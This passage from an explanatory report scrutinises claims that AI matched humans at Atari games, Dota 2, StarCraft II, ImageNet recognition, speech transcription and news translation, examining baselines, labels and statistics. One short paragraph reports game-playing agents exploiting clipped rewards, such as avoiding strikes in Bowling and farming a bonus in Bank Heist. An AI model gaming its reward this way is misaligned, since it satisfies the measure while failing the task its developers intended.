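| Private Eye | 34 | 69,571 | 101,800 | 68 |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 30.5 | 864 | 3.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 243 | 6,952 | 290,090 | 2.3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 1,219,200 | 0.4 |
| Video Pinball | 15,721 | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | 0.002 |

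The tester was close to the best possible at Skiing but barely better than random button-pressing at Video Pinball, so a program that matches the tester, scoring 100 on DeepMind's scale, could be excellent at the first game and very weak at the second. Averages across games are even less informative. The world records have a mean of 99,300 on that scale, and more than four-fifths of it comes from Video Pinball. Their median is 4,400, compared with about 200 for Rainbow, one of the best programs of 2017.

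Toromanoff and colleagues then tested Rainbow and their own improved version of it on a scale where the world record is 100. The improved version had a median score of 3.1 and beat the record in four games. This standard is harsh because a record is the best game anyone has ever submitted, while the program's score was an average over 100 games. Even the record holder's average would usually be below 100. The low median is good evidence that the program was not superhuman, but it doesn't show that an ordinary player would have beaten it.

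Toromanoff and colleagues also found that scores depend heavily on the rules of the test. Many earlier teams stopped each game after 5 or 30 minutes. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a good program never dies, so its score mainly reflects the time limit, while people set their records over several hours. Atari games also run identically every time, which lets a program memorize a sequence of moves. To prevent this, they used "sticky actions", which make the console repeat the program's previous move a quarter of the time. They also stopped telling the program during training when it had lost a life, and made it choose among all 18 joystick moves even in games that use only a few. With a 30-minute limit, these changes cut Rainbow's median from 4.2 to 2.6.

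Some of the programs failed in odd ways. To make learning stable, researchers often treat any gain in score as a single point. In Bowling, knocking down the pins one by one then earned more points than a strike, so the program learned to avoid strikes. In Bank Heist, it spent the whole game collecting a bonus that kept reappearing.

Forecasters adopted DeepMind's scale too. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) looked back at his prediction of "superhuman" play at Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017. He had defined superhuman as 120% of the tester's score, or about 5,700 points, which is less than half of 1% of the human record. No program reached that score reliably, and he marked the forecast false. He had also predicted that the best median across games would reach 400 to 500, and a program called Ape-X managed 434. But Ape-X used far more computing power and practice than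 earlier programs. Among programs with resources similar to those used in 2016, the best median he could find was 223.

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, described the first program to outscore the human tester in all 57 games of a standard Atari set. The last few games were hard for two reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge and a few others, a player may need hundreds of moves to earn the first point. In Skiing, the player gets no score until the end of the run, when each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, which makes it hard for a program to identify the early move that caused a penalty. Agent57 received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It also learned 32 styles of play, which varied in how much they explored and how much weight they gave to later points over immediate ones. A selection mechanism favoured whichever style was earning the most points in the current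 game.

Agent57 passed the tester in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing. That is about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. Skiing came last partly because the tester was so good at it.

Badia and colleagues also changed how they averaged scores. MuZero, another DeepMind program, had a higher median score than Agent57 (2,382 against 1,933) but played Venture no better than at random. They therefore capped each game's score at 100 before taking the mean, which gave Agent57 exactly 100 and MuZero 90. The cap makes sense for testing whether a program is competent at every game, but it discards all information about how far the program surpasses the tester. They also reported the highest average that each program reached at any point in training, which slightly inflates the results.

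As Brundage explained, the "one program" that plays 57 Atari games is a separate copy for each game, trained from scratch with the same settings. Other researchers have found that small changes to a game can ruin a trained copy's play.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes MEME, a successor to Agent57 that outscored the human tester in every game with about a two-hundredth of Agent57's experience, or roughly 75 days of play per game. The paper also lists Agent57's score in each game, which allows comparison with the world records. In the first twelve games in alphabetical order, Agent57 beat the record in Assault, Battle Zone and, narrowly, Alien, and nearly matched it in Boxing. It got only 3% of the way from random play to the record in Berzerk, and 1% in Asteroids.

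*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) reports medians of about 25 to 51 on the world-record scale for four newer programs. *GDI* (2021), which introduced two of the four, used the scores from its rivals' original papers instead of rerunning the programs under Toromanoff's rules. Some of the improvement since 2019 may therefore come from easier conditions. Most of it is probably real, though, because the new medians are 8 to 16 times the 2019 median of 3.1, and stricter conditions had cut Rainbow's median by only a little over a third.

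### Ms. Pac-Man

The AI Index has a separate entry for one Atari game, Ms. Pac-Man. In 2017 Maluuba, a Canadian company that Microsoft had bought, announced a program that reached the game's maximum score.

Maluuba designed its program specifically for Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers divided the task by hand among more than 150 small learners, each responsible for one thing, such as reaching a particular pellet or avoiding a particular ghost. A coordinator combined the learners' scores for the possible moves and chose one. The researchers also wrote code to locate the objects on the screen. The program stored sequences of moves that had cleared a level and replayed them when that level recurred. This replay works only because the game runs identically each time, and it would have failed with sticky actions.

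The AI Index gives the maximum score as 999,900, but Microsoft's figure of 999,990 is almost certainly right, because points come in tens and the counter has six digits. This is the largest score the game can display, so reaching it doesn't show that the program played perfectly.

Both figures are more than three times the human record of 290,090. This makes the entry one of the few early ones that are superhuman in the strict sense, although it includes no human score. The general-purpose program of Toromanoff and colleagues averaged about 6,100, less than the tester's score. Most of the difference comes from the Maluuba researchers' knowledge of Ms. Pac-Man, so Maluuba's score is weak evidence of what a program could do in a game that nobody had analysed for it.

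### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, chosen from a roster of well over a hundred. OpenAI Five used five copies of a neural network, one per hero, and learned by playing against itself. According to the AI Index, it played 180 years' worth of games a day.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the matches up to that spring. OpenAI began in 2017 with a one-against-one version of Dota 2, in which its program beat Dendi, one of the best-known professionals. In 2018 OpenAI moved to full teams and beat a group of semi-professionals ranked in the top 1% of players.

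OpenAI had to simplify the game to get that far. It limited the choice of heroes and at first left out Roshan, a powerful monster that is risky to fight and often decides a match. It also gave each player their own invulnerable courier, while the normal game had one courier per team, which could be killed. Many players objected to these changes. By August 2018, OpenAI had dropped most of the restrictions, though not the one on heroes, and OpenAI Five lost to professionals that month at The International, the game's biggest tournament.

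In April 2019 a new version of OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. If the teams had been equally good, OpenAI Five would have had a one in four chance of winning both games, so the match alone is weak evidence that it was better. Both teams also chose from only 17 heroes, which allows about 5 million pairings of teams, compared with more than 10 quadrillion with the full roster. Much of a professional's skill lies in knowing how unusual combinations work.

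OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 competitive games. Most of the opponents were much weaker than OG, but anyone could play, and they could keep trying until they found something that worked. One team won ten games in a row, around a quarter of all the program's losses. If the program had a 0.6% chance of losing each game regardless of the opponent, the probability of a given run of ten losses would be about 6 in 10²³. The 99.4% win rate therefore clearly didn't apply to that team, which had very probably found a weakness.

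The AI Index of December 2019 still described OpenAI Five as a program that beat amateurs and had "failed to beat a professional human team", which was eight months out of date. The mistake is unusual for the list because it understates the program's ability. A corrected entry would mention the win over the world champions and the restriction to a pool of 17 heroes.

### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and commands dozens of units at once, all in real time. In January 2019 DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), in private matches, each by five games to none.

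The terms favoured AlphaStar. All the games took place on one map, and both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, though TLO normally played a different one. DeepMind also used a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so neither player could learn from one game how to beat it in the next.

The most disputed difference was how much of the map each player could see at once. A human player sees one part and has to move a camera to see the rest. AlphaStar received information from the whole map, apart from the areas that the game hides from both players. In a live match during the broadcast that revealed these wins, DeepMind used a new version that had to move a camera, and MaNa won. The camera may have caused AlphaStar's loss, as many people concluded, but DeepMind had trained the new version for only about a week, MaNa had already played five games against similar programs,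 and the live match was a single game.

The other dispute was about speed. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. That average is misleading because AlphaStar briefly exceeded 1,000 actions a minute in battles, and its actions were precise, while many of a human player's clicks are repeats that do nothing. Canaan and colleagues reported that the main criticism was that AlphaStar controlled many units at once too efficiently.

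DeepMind dealt with much of this in a paper that *Nature* published in October 2019. The new AlphaStar saw the game through an in-game camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. This limit, equal to 264 actions a minute, applied even in battle and was roughly the old version's average. AlphaStar played anonymously on the normal maps against ordinary opponents on the game's public ranking system. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

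This is a weaker claim than beating a top professional, because the league has about 200 places in each region and the best professionals are far better than most of its members. But the evidence for it is much stronger. The AI Index of December 2019 lists only the exhibition. Its entry describes AlphaStar as developed by DeepMind "to beat a top professional player" and omits the camera and the live loss. One limitation of the *Nature* result is that AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents couldn't study it and look for weaknesses, as the public could with OpenAI Five.

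### What "fair" can mean

Canaan and colleagues proposed a taxonomy for such complaints, because a contest can be fair in one way and unfair in another. The matches in this section involved at least five kinds of difference:

- **Perception.** OpenAI Five received the health and attack strength of every visible unit as numbers. A person has to click on the units one at a time to find this out.
- **Reaction time.** OpenAI gave its program a delay of 200 milliseconds, which is within the human range. The AI researcher Mike Cook noted that it still interrupted spells and combined abilities in ways that looked impossible for people. A human can react that fast to something expected, but OpenAI Five could do so whatever happened and wherever it happened.
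- **Precision.** OpenAI Five issued a command by specifying an ability, a target, an offset and a delay of one to four frames. A person has to press keys and aim a mouse. A Motherboard article called the program's interface "basically cheating" and noted that tournaments have disqualified people for using programmable mice.
- **Practice.** OpenAI Five played more Dota 2 in a day than any person could in a lifetime.
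- **Knowledge.** This can favour people. Someone who has never seen an Atari game can guess that ladders are for climbing and skulls are bad, as Toromanoff and colleagues pointed out, while DQN had to learn everything from the score. Maluuba's researchers, on the other hand, gave their program a lot of help.

Canaan and colleagues concluded that no completely fair comparison is possible, and that a machine could be "human-level" in a meaningful sense only if it were human, or very nearly so, in body and social life as well as mind. This is a reasonable objection to treating a game as a test of human-level intelligence, as they intended, but it is too strong for narrower claims. It is possible to establish whether a program can beat professionals at Dota 2 through a particular interface, and a list entry can describe that interface. Canaan and colleagues also cite a commentator who welcomed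 AlphaStar's unit control because DeepMind aimed to develop techniques for real problems, where it makes sense for a machine to use its strengths.

Researchers can also find out how much an advantage matters by removing it, as DeepMind did in the work behind the AI Index's 2018 entry on Capture the Flag. In this game, a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena with simplified graphics, two teams try to steal each other's flag. DeepMind's agents learned from the picture on the screen, as a human player does, and won more often than strong human players, both as opponents and as teammates.

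The agents also reacted faster and aimed better than people, so their wins might have had little to do with tactics. The researchers tested this by slowing the agents' reactions and worsening their aim to human levels, and the agents still did better than the human players. This experiment is much more informative than reporting average actions per minute, but it did not equalise practice, since each agent had played about 450,000 games.

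## Recognising objects in photographs: the ImageNet claim

In a test of object recognition, people have to decide which answers are right, whereas Atari games calculate the score automatically. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that crowdworkers sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017 researchers ran a yearly competition on a smaller version with 1,000 categories. In the AI Index entry, which is based on that competition, machine error fell from 28% to less than 3%, compared with "about 5%" for people. The human figure comes from one man, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 photographs.

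### The task

Programs in the competition learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then made five guesses for each of 100,000 new ones. Each photograph had one official label, and a program made an error if none of its five guesses matched it. The organisers allowed five guesses because many photographs show several things.

Error rates on ImageNet depend heavily on how many guesses are allowed. One Microsoft network from 2015 was wrong 21.6% of the time with one guess and 5.7% of the time with five. Researchers now mostly report first-guess accuracy, as does the chart in Our World in Data's *ImageNet* (2024), and the best classifiers get about 91% on that measure. Comparing this with "95% for people" doesn't show that machines are still behind, because the human figure allows five guesses.

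Until 2019 the AI Index listed this task as "object detection", a separate event in the same competition. Programs in that event had to find the objects in a picture and draw a box around each. In 2014 the best detection entry scored 43.9 out of 100 for average precision, while the best classification entry labelled 93.3% of photographs correctly. By using the wrong name, the AI Index applied the human-level claim to a much harder task.

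### Where "about 5%" comes from

Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, compared people with GoogLeNet, Google's winning program from that year. They built a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. Annotators could scroll through the list or search it before clicking on five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who practised first.

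Karpathy, one of the researchers, practised on 500 photographs before labelling his 1,500. His error rate was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. The other annotator practised on only 100 and labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0% against GoogLeNet's 5.8% on those 258. The two annotators averaged about a minute per photograph, so Karpathy's 1,500 took roughly 25 hours.

In 2014, a well-practised person could still beat the best program. Russakovsky and colleagues gave a p-value of 0.022 for Karpathy's lead over GoogLeNet, but their test didn't account for both having labelled the same photographs. Karpathy alone was right on 72 of them and GoogLeNet alone on 46. If the two were equally good, a split at least that favourable to Karpathy would occur only about 1% of the time, so the evidence for his lead was stronger than the paper suggested.

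The date at which machines became "human-level" depends on whose errors count as the baseline:

| Human error | Who it describes | First competition winner below it |
|---|---|---|
| 12.0% | The less practised annotator, 258 photographs | 2013 (11.7%) |
| 5.1% | Karpathy, 1,500 photographs | 2015 (3.57%) |
| 2.4% | Both annotators combined, 204 photographs | 2017 (2.25%) |

The 2.4% figure counts a photograph as correct if either annotator got it right. This is generous, because it gives the pair up to ten guesses, and the figure rests on only five errors. But it shows that the two people mostly made different mistakes, so a small team might well have beaten Karpathy. He thought that about 3% was an optimistic estimate of his own error rate without "silly errors".

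ImageNet has no equivalent of the world chess champion to use as a human baseline. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* points out that sorting ImageNet photographs isn't a popular human activity, so nobody knows how well highly talented and trained people would do.

### A margin of two photographs

In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015), a Microsoft team led by Kaiming He reported an error rate of 4.94%. They wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first published result to surpass humans in the competition. A Google team soon reported 4.8%.

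On a sample of 1,500 photographs, 4.94% would be about 74 errors. Karpathy made 76. The 95% margin of error on his score is:

**1.96 × √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1500) ≈ 1.1 percentage points**

His long-run error rate could therefore easily have been anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%, and the Microsoft result doesn't show which of the two was better. (The program's own score is much more precise, because the competition tested it on 100,000 photographs.)

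The Microsoft team also combined the guesses of six networks. Its best single network had an error rate of 5.7% on a different set of ImageNet photographs, slightly higher than Karpathy's. The team wrote that a better result on this dataset didn't show that machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that their program still made mistakes that people would easily avoid. For example, it got 38% of the photographs labelled "spotlight" wrong.

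In December 2015 another Microsoft program, ResNet, won the competition with an error rate of 3.57%. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits ResNet as the first to beat the human figure. A result beating that figure had been published ten months earlier, but ResNet is a defensible choice because its lead was too large to be explained by the size of Karpathy's sample.

### What Karpathy and GoogLeNet got wrong

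Russakovsky and colleagues went through both sets of errors by hand and estimated how many had each cause. The table leaves out some rarer causes.

| Cause | Karpathy (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Overlooked that the category existed | 18 | – |
| Several objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Official label wrong | About 5 | About 5 |
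| Too few example pictures | 4 | – |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or shadow | 0 | 6 |

More than 120 of the 1,000 categories are breeds of dog. Karpathy made 46 of his 76 errors by confusing breeds or species, or by overlooking a category. His error rate would have been 3.9% without the errors from overlooked categories, and 2.0% without the breed and species errors as well.

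Most of these errors come from too little study or poor memory rather than poor eyesight. Counting them is still fair, because telling a Kelpie from other brown dogs is part of the task and a useful skill for a program. But the overall score depends heavily on which categories are on the list. On a list of household objects with no dogs, Karpathy would probably have beaten GoogLeNet by much more, and the Microsoft team might have had no human-level claim in 2015.

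GoogLeNet made different kinds of errors from Karpathy's. It missed objects such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand. Karpathy could identify the quill from a few barely visible feathers and the way the person was holding it. So a program and a person with the same score can have quite different abilities.

### Wrong labels

A program's score also depends on the official labels, as it does in medical image reading. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that about 0.3% of the labels were wrong, based on five errors among Karpathy's 1,500 photographs. Later researchers found many more errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. This separate set has public labels, and researchers now usually report their scores on it.

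Seven annotators received training and worked on related categories in batches, so nobody had to keep all 1,000 in mind. They studied the photographs in each category, rewrote its definition where necessary, and marked every object that a viewer would notice immediately. They could also see suggestions from several AI models.

Volkov and colleagues found that:

- about 12% of the original labels were wrong
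- 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from more than one category
- 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories (these are included in the 12%)

Two differences in method explain some of the gap between 0.3% and 12%. The 2014 researchers looked at errors, and a wrong label produces no error if it is among the five guesses. The 2026 team also applied a stricter standard. For example, the annotators traced a picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that it showed a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake. The 2026 labels aren't final either, because none of the annotators was a wildlife expert, the models' suggestions may have influenced them, and they were still checking their work when the paper came out. Four earlier relabelling projects had found more than one category in only 11.0% to 21.6% of photographs.

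Even so, a 12% share of wrong labels is a problem for a human-level claim based on error rates of 5% and below. If the competition's test photographs have about as many wrong labels, somebody who named only things that were really in each picture would have an error rate of about 12%, even with perfect eyesight and five guesses, because none of their guesses would match the wrong labels. In that case, Karpathy and the winning programs can only have scored so much better by also guessing some of the wrong labels that ImageNet's labellers had used. They could do this honestly, by listing two similar snakes as separate guesses, but it means that a lower error rate at this level partly reflects better prediction of the labellers' mistakes.

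The 2026 results suggest that programs do learn those mistakes. The best classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested, EVA-02, gets 91.3% of first guesses right by the old labels and 91.4% by the new ones, leaving out the photographs with no valid category. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 goes from 72.5% to 77.6%. Unlike GPT-5.4, EVA-02 was trained specifically on ImageNet's labels. The old label was wrong on 4,150 photographs for which a correct one existed. EVA-02's published scores imply that it gave the old, wrong label on at least a third of these, about as often as it gave a correct one. A program choosing among 1,000 categories is unlikely to pick the same wrong one so often without having learned it from the data, although some of these photographs are hard, and a classifier could confuse two kinds of snake even if its training labels were correct.

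### New photographs, drawings and crops

When the competition ended in 2017, the AI Index's chart switched to results on the validation set. As the 2018 edition noted, this left no held-out test set. Researchers can try many versions of a program on the public photographs and keep the best one, which raises scores without necessarily making the program better on new photographs.

The obvious check is to collect new photographs. Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this in 2019 with ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 photographs that they gathered by closely following the original procedure. If a program does much worse on a set like this, its original score was a poor guide to how well it would do on new pictures. But following the original procedure also reproduces its labelling errors. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many by looking at photographs on which two quite different models agreed with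 each other. On ImageNetV2 the models agreed on 6,801 photographs, and the official label contradicted them on 11.15%. On ImageNet with its new labels, the figure was 4.74%. The difference suggests at least 436 wrong labels:

**(0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801 ≈ 436**

This assumes that the two models make the same mistake equally often on both sets. That is reasonable for ImageNetV2, which contains similar photographs. The same method gives 2,861 wrong labels for a set of sketches, but the assumption is much less safe there because two models could easily misread a sketch in the same way. In either case, a program can lose several points on a new test set without being any worse at recognising objects.

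In 2014, machines were weak at recognising distorted and unusual images. Photo filters or abstract depictions caused 19 of GoogLeNet's errors and none of Karpathy's. This weakness has since shrunk but not disappeared. Volkov and colleagues marked 410 photographs whose only labelled object was a toy, drawing or other imitation. Compared with its accuracy on single-category photographs generally, EfficientNetV2, an older classifier, was 10 percentage points less accurate on these, and EVA-02 was 4 points less accurate. GPT-5.4 was only about 2 points less accurate, which is within the margin of error for so few photographs. The researchers didn't test people on the same images, so the results don't show whether machines have caught up.

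Volkov and colleagues also cropped the photographs so that each crop contained exactly one labelled object and as much of its surroundings as possible. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. When they cropped tightly around every object, including small ones, it fell to 58%. The classifiers evidently rely a good deal on the rest of the scene. People do too, as Karpathy's success with the quill shows. A person might also struggle to identify a distant object, such as a sock, from a tight crop.

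### The claim in 2026

The narrow claim is true. With five guesses and the official labels, programs overtook Karpathy in 2015, and by 2017 the best had less than half his error rate. This doesn't show that machines are better than people at recognising objects, and an ImageNet score isn't even a good way to rank machines. With one guess and the old labels, the best single network in the Microsoft team's February 2015 paper got 78.4% of the validation photographs right. That is about six points more than GPT-5.4, which can also answer questions about a picture and read the text in it. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, got 60.6%, according to *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (2025). General-purpose models have improved a lot, but they are still poor at this task, which is to pick, from 1,000 labels, the one a crowdworker approved more than a decade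 ago.

In a recent case study from the relabelling work, annotators reviewed difficult photographs on which GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, had disagreed with them. In about half of these cases they accepted its answer or added it to their own, even though they were trained and could take their time and look things up. In the other half they decided that they had been right. The study looked only at disagreements and the annotators judged their own work, so these results don't measure the accuracy of either the annotators or the model. Volkov and colleagues concluded that a model alone now labels photographs better than untrained crowdworkers do, and that trained people working with a model do better than either alone.

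## Human parity in speech transcription and news translation

Two careful transcribers will write down the same phone call slightly differently, and a Chinese sentence has many good English translations, whereas every ImageNet photograph has one official label, even if it is sometimes wrong. The AI Index credits Microsoft, together with IBM, for speech recognition in 2017, and Microsoft for Chinese–English translation in 2018. Microsoft claimed human parity in both areas, and each claim depended heavily on which people the company chose for the comparison.

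### Counting wrong words

Switchboard is a collection of phone calls from the 1990s in which two strangers discuss an assigned topic. The usual test, from the US standards agency NIST, dates from 2000. Its Switchboard part has 40 speakers and about 21,400 words. A second part, CallHome, is similar in size and has friends and relatives talking about whatever they like.

Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate:

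**word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript**

Suppose somebody says "I think it was in the other room" and the transcript reads "I think was and the other room too". The transcriber has dropped "it", written "and" for "in", and added "too". That makes three errors in eight spoken words, an error rate of 37.5%. Because added words count as errors, a bad enough transcript can score above 100%.

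Word error rate counts all words equally, so a missing "not" is no worse than a missing "oh". *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) lists the most common confusions on Switchboard. IBM's system most often confused "and" with "in", while the best human transcriber most often confused "oh" with a hesitation such as "um". At least 42 of that transcriber's errors involved hesitations, murmured acknowledgements or half-spoken words, which few readers of a transcript would care about. Those errors amount to about 0.2% of the words in the test, twice the margin by which Microsoft's system beat people.

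### Two human baselines for the same phone calls

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported that Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard, against 5.9% for professional transcribers, and 11.0% against 11.3% on CallHome. The system's lead on Switchboard was about 21 words. Treating every word as an independent trial gives each score a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, and the real margin is wider because errors cluster in the speech of a few difficult speakers. The result is therefore best read as a tie, though Xiong and colleagues wrote that the system "edges past the human benchmark".

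For years researchers had put human error on this task at 4%. Xiong and colleagues traced that figure to a "personal communication" and decided to measure the error rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings every week to a commercial transcription firm, where one person typed a transcript from scratch and a second listened and corrected it. One week Microsoft included the test recordings without telling the transcribers. The transcribers heard the same short clips as the system, with only one side of the conversation. This made the voices easier to separate but hid what the other person had just said.

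This is a good measure of how well transcribers do on an ordinary working day, which is how Xiong and colleagues described their figure, but not of how well people can transcribe speech at their best.

IBM thought the 5.9% human error rate looked high and hired another firm, Appen, to measure it again. Appen chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the transcription rules. The transcribers listened to each recording three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of audio. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked their work. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021), which compares the two set-ups, reports that IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment.

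| Word error rate, % | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1, 5.6 | 8.7, 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3, 5.1 | 6.9, 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7, 5.2 | 8.0, 7.6 |
| IBM's system | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Saon and colleagues took the lowest error rate among the checked transcribers, 5.1%, as the human level and concluded that nobody had reached parity yet. IBM had an obvious motive to deny its rival a milestone, but its own system also fell short of that level.

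On Switchboard, whether a system matches humans depends on which human transcripts it is compared with. IBM's system beat transcriber 1's checked transcript and transcriber 3's unchecked one, while Microsoft's did worse than all three checked transcripts. Picking the best of three people after seeing their scores also slightly overstates human accuracy, although transcriber 2 came first on both parts of the test and so was probably better than the others. The gap between the 5.1% and 5.5% error rates is about 86 words, which could still be partly luck.

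On CallHome, however, all three of IBM's transcribers beat both companies' systems, even before anyone had checked their work. IBM's system made about 50% more errors than the best of them. Saon and colleagues suggested that Microsoft's human error rate, 11.3%, was so much higher because its transcribers had left out far more words, which would mean that Microsoft's system had reached parity with people who were skipping words.

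Saon and colleagues also explained why the machines did so much better on Switchboard than on CallHome. Of Switchboard's 40 test speakers, 36 also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations, and the systems are good at memorising how a particular person talks. Nearly all the training data also consisted of polite conversation between strangers. IBM's system generalised poorly to CallHome, which most people would consider the same task. Its error rate almost doubled, from 5.5% on Switchboard to 10.3% on CallHome, while the best human transcriber's rose by only a third.

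Accuracy also depends on who is speaking. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial speech recognisers, including Microsoft's and IBM's, on interviews with Americans and found much higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. An average over a test set can hide such a gap.

The AI Index entry put Microsoft and IBM in "close range" of human parity on Switchboard. Unusually for the list, this wording was more cautious than the title of the paper behind it. It was right for Switchboard but would have been wrong for CallHome.

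### Microsoft's Chinese–English claim

Word error rate assumes that there is a correct transcript, but translation has no single correct answer. Automatic scores such as BLEU measure how much a translation overlaps with a human reference translation, so they penalise a good translation that uses other words. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, called this approach "nearly useless" for judging work of near-human quality and used human judges instead.

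Microsoft researchers tested their system on Chinese news from the 2017 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where people rate the competing systems every year. The system used several neural networks to generate possible translations of each sentence and another program to rank them.

The raters were bilingual crowd workers. A rater saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation, without knowing where the translation came from, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately it conveyed the meaning of the source. Three people scored each translation. The researchers occasionally included a deliberately damaged translation and discarded the work of raters who failed to notice. Because some raters are stricter than others, they also converted each score into standard deviations above or below the rater's own average.

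Hassan and colleagues defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. They added that translations at parity can still contain errors, and that the result may not carry over to other languages or kinds of text.

The table shows the average scores. Translations in different groups differ significantly, and those in the same group do not.

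| Translation | Average score | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, three versions of the system | 68.6 to 69.0 | 1 |
| Human, translated from scratch | 68.5 | 1 |
| Human, correcting Google Translate's output | 67.3 | 2 |
| Sogou, the best system of the 2017 contest | 62.3 | 3 |
| Human, the contest's own reference | 62.1 | 3 |
| Microsoft Translator and Google Translate, October 2017 | 56.0 and 54.1 | 4 |

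The scores for three sets of human translations of the same news differ by more than six points. Microsoft based its claim on the best set, which it had paid a translation company to produce because it knew the contest's reference contained errors. That was the right choice, but the comparison also shows how easy it is to meet the definition of "human parity". Measured against the contest's own reference, Sogou's system from the year before had already achieved it, since the two are in the same group, and Microsoft's system would have been well above human level.

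### Raters, context and the language of the original

Hassan and colleagues planned to release their translations and ratings. Other researchers soon examined the claim in detail and found three problems with the study's design.

One problem was the choice of raters. Hassan and colleagues complained that many crowd workers who produce reference translations seem to have "only a rudimentary grasp" of one of the two languages, and often run the text through an online translator. Yet they also recruited their raters from a crowd. The damaged translations would expose a rater who was clicking at random, but probably not one who was trying but had mediocre Chinese. In 2018 Antonio Toral and colleagues had professional translators and non-experts compare the human and machine translations. The professionals agreed with one another more often and were better at telling the two kinds apart.

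Another problem was that the raters judged sentences one at a time. Chinese often omits pronouns and doesn't mark tense on verbs, so a translator may need the previous sentence to know whether to write "he will" or "they did". A system that translates each sentence separately can spell a politician's name two ways in the same article, or call a company a bank in one sentence and a fund in the next. A rater who sees only one of those sentences can't notice the inconsistency. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested this in 2018 by showing professional translators the human and machine versions side by side, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole documents. The translators preferred the human version more strongly when they read whole documents.

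The remaining problem was that some of the Chinese news in the test set had been translated from English for the contest. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text and to keep traces of the first language's structure, so translating it back into English is easier than translating news originally written in Chinese. Translating it back also serves no practical need. When Toral and colleagues looked only at articles first written in Chinese, they found evidence that the machine had not reached parity.

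All three flaws favoured the machine, though this doesn't mean that Microsoft designed the test to win. Crowd ratings of single sentences were common practice at the time. They had worked tolerably well when machine translations were so bad that raters could spot the errors without context, but the shortcuts mattered more as the machines improved.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't equality

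Even with perfect raters, Microsoft's definition of parity would have a statistical flaw, because a study can find no significant difference simply by being too small to detect one.

With *n* independent ratings of each of two systems, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages, in standard deviations, is roughly:

**1.96 × √(2/n)**

In Microsoft's data, one standard deviation is about 21 points on the slider. With only 50 ratings per system, the margin would have been 0.39 standard deviations, or about 8 points. Sogou's system scored 6 points below the human translation, and a study of that size would have missed the difference about two times in three. A researcher with a modest budget could then have claimed human parity for a system that was clearly worse than people.

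An evaluation can also miss differences between systems by accident. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes a subsample of ratings from the 2024 WMT contest in which seven of the eight systems compared were grouped together because they showed no significant differences. It attributes this partly to the small sample. The result doesn't show that the seven were equally good, and different rating methods produced different rankings.

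In 2020, Yvette Graham, Barry Haddow and Philipp Koehn raised the problem of low statistical power in parity claims. Statistical power is a test's chance of detecting a real difference. Low power helps researchers who hope to find no difference, so a claim of parity may just reflect a test too weak to find the gap.

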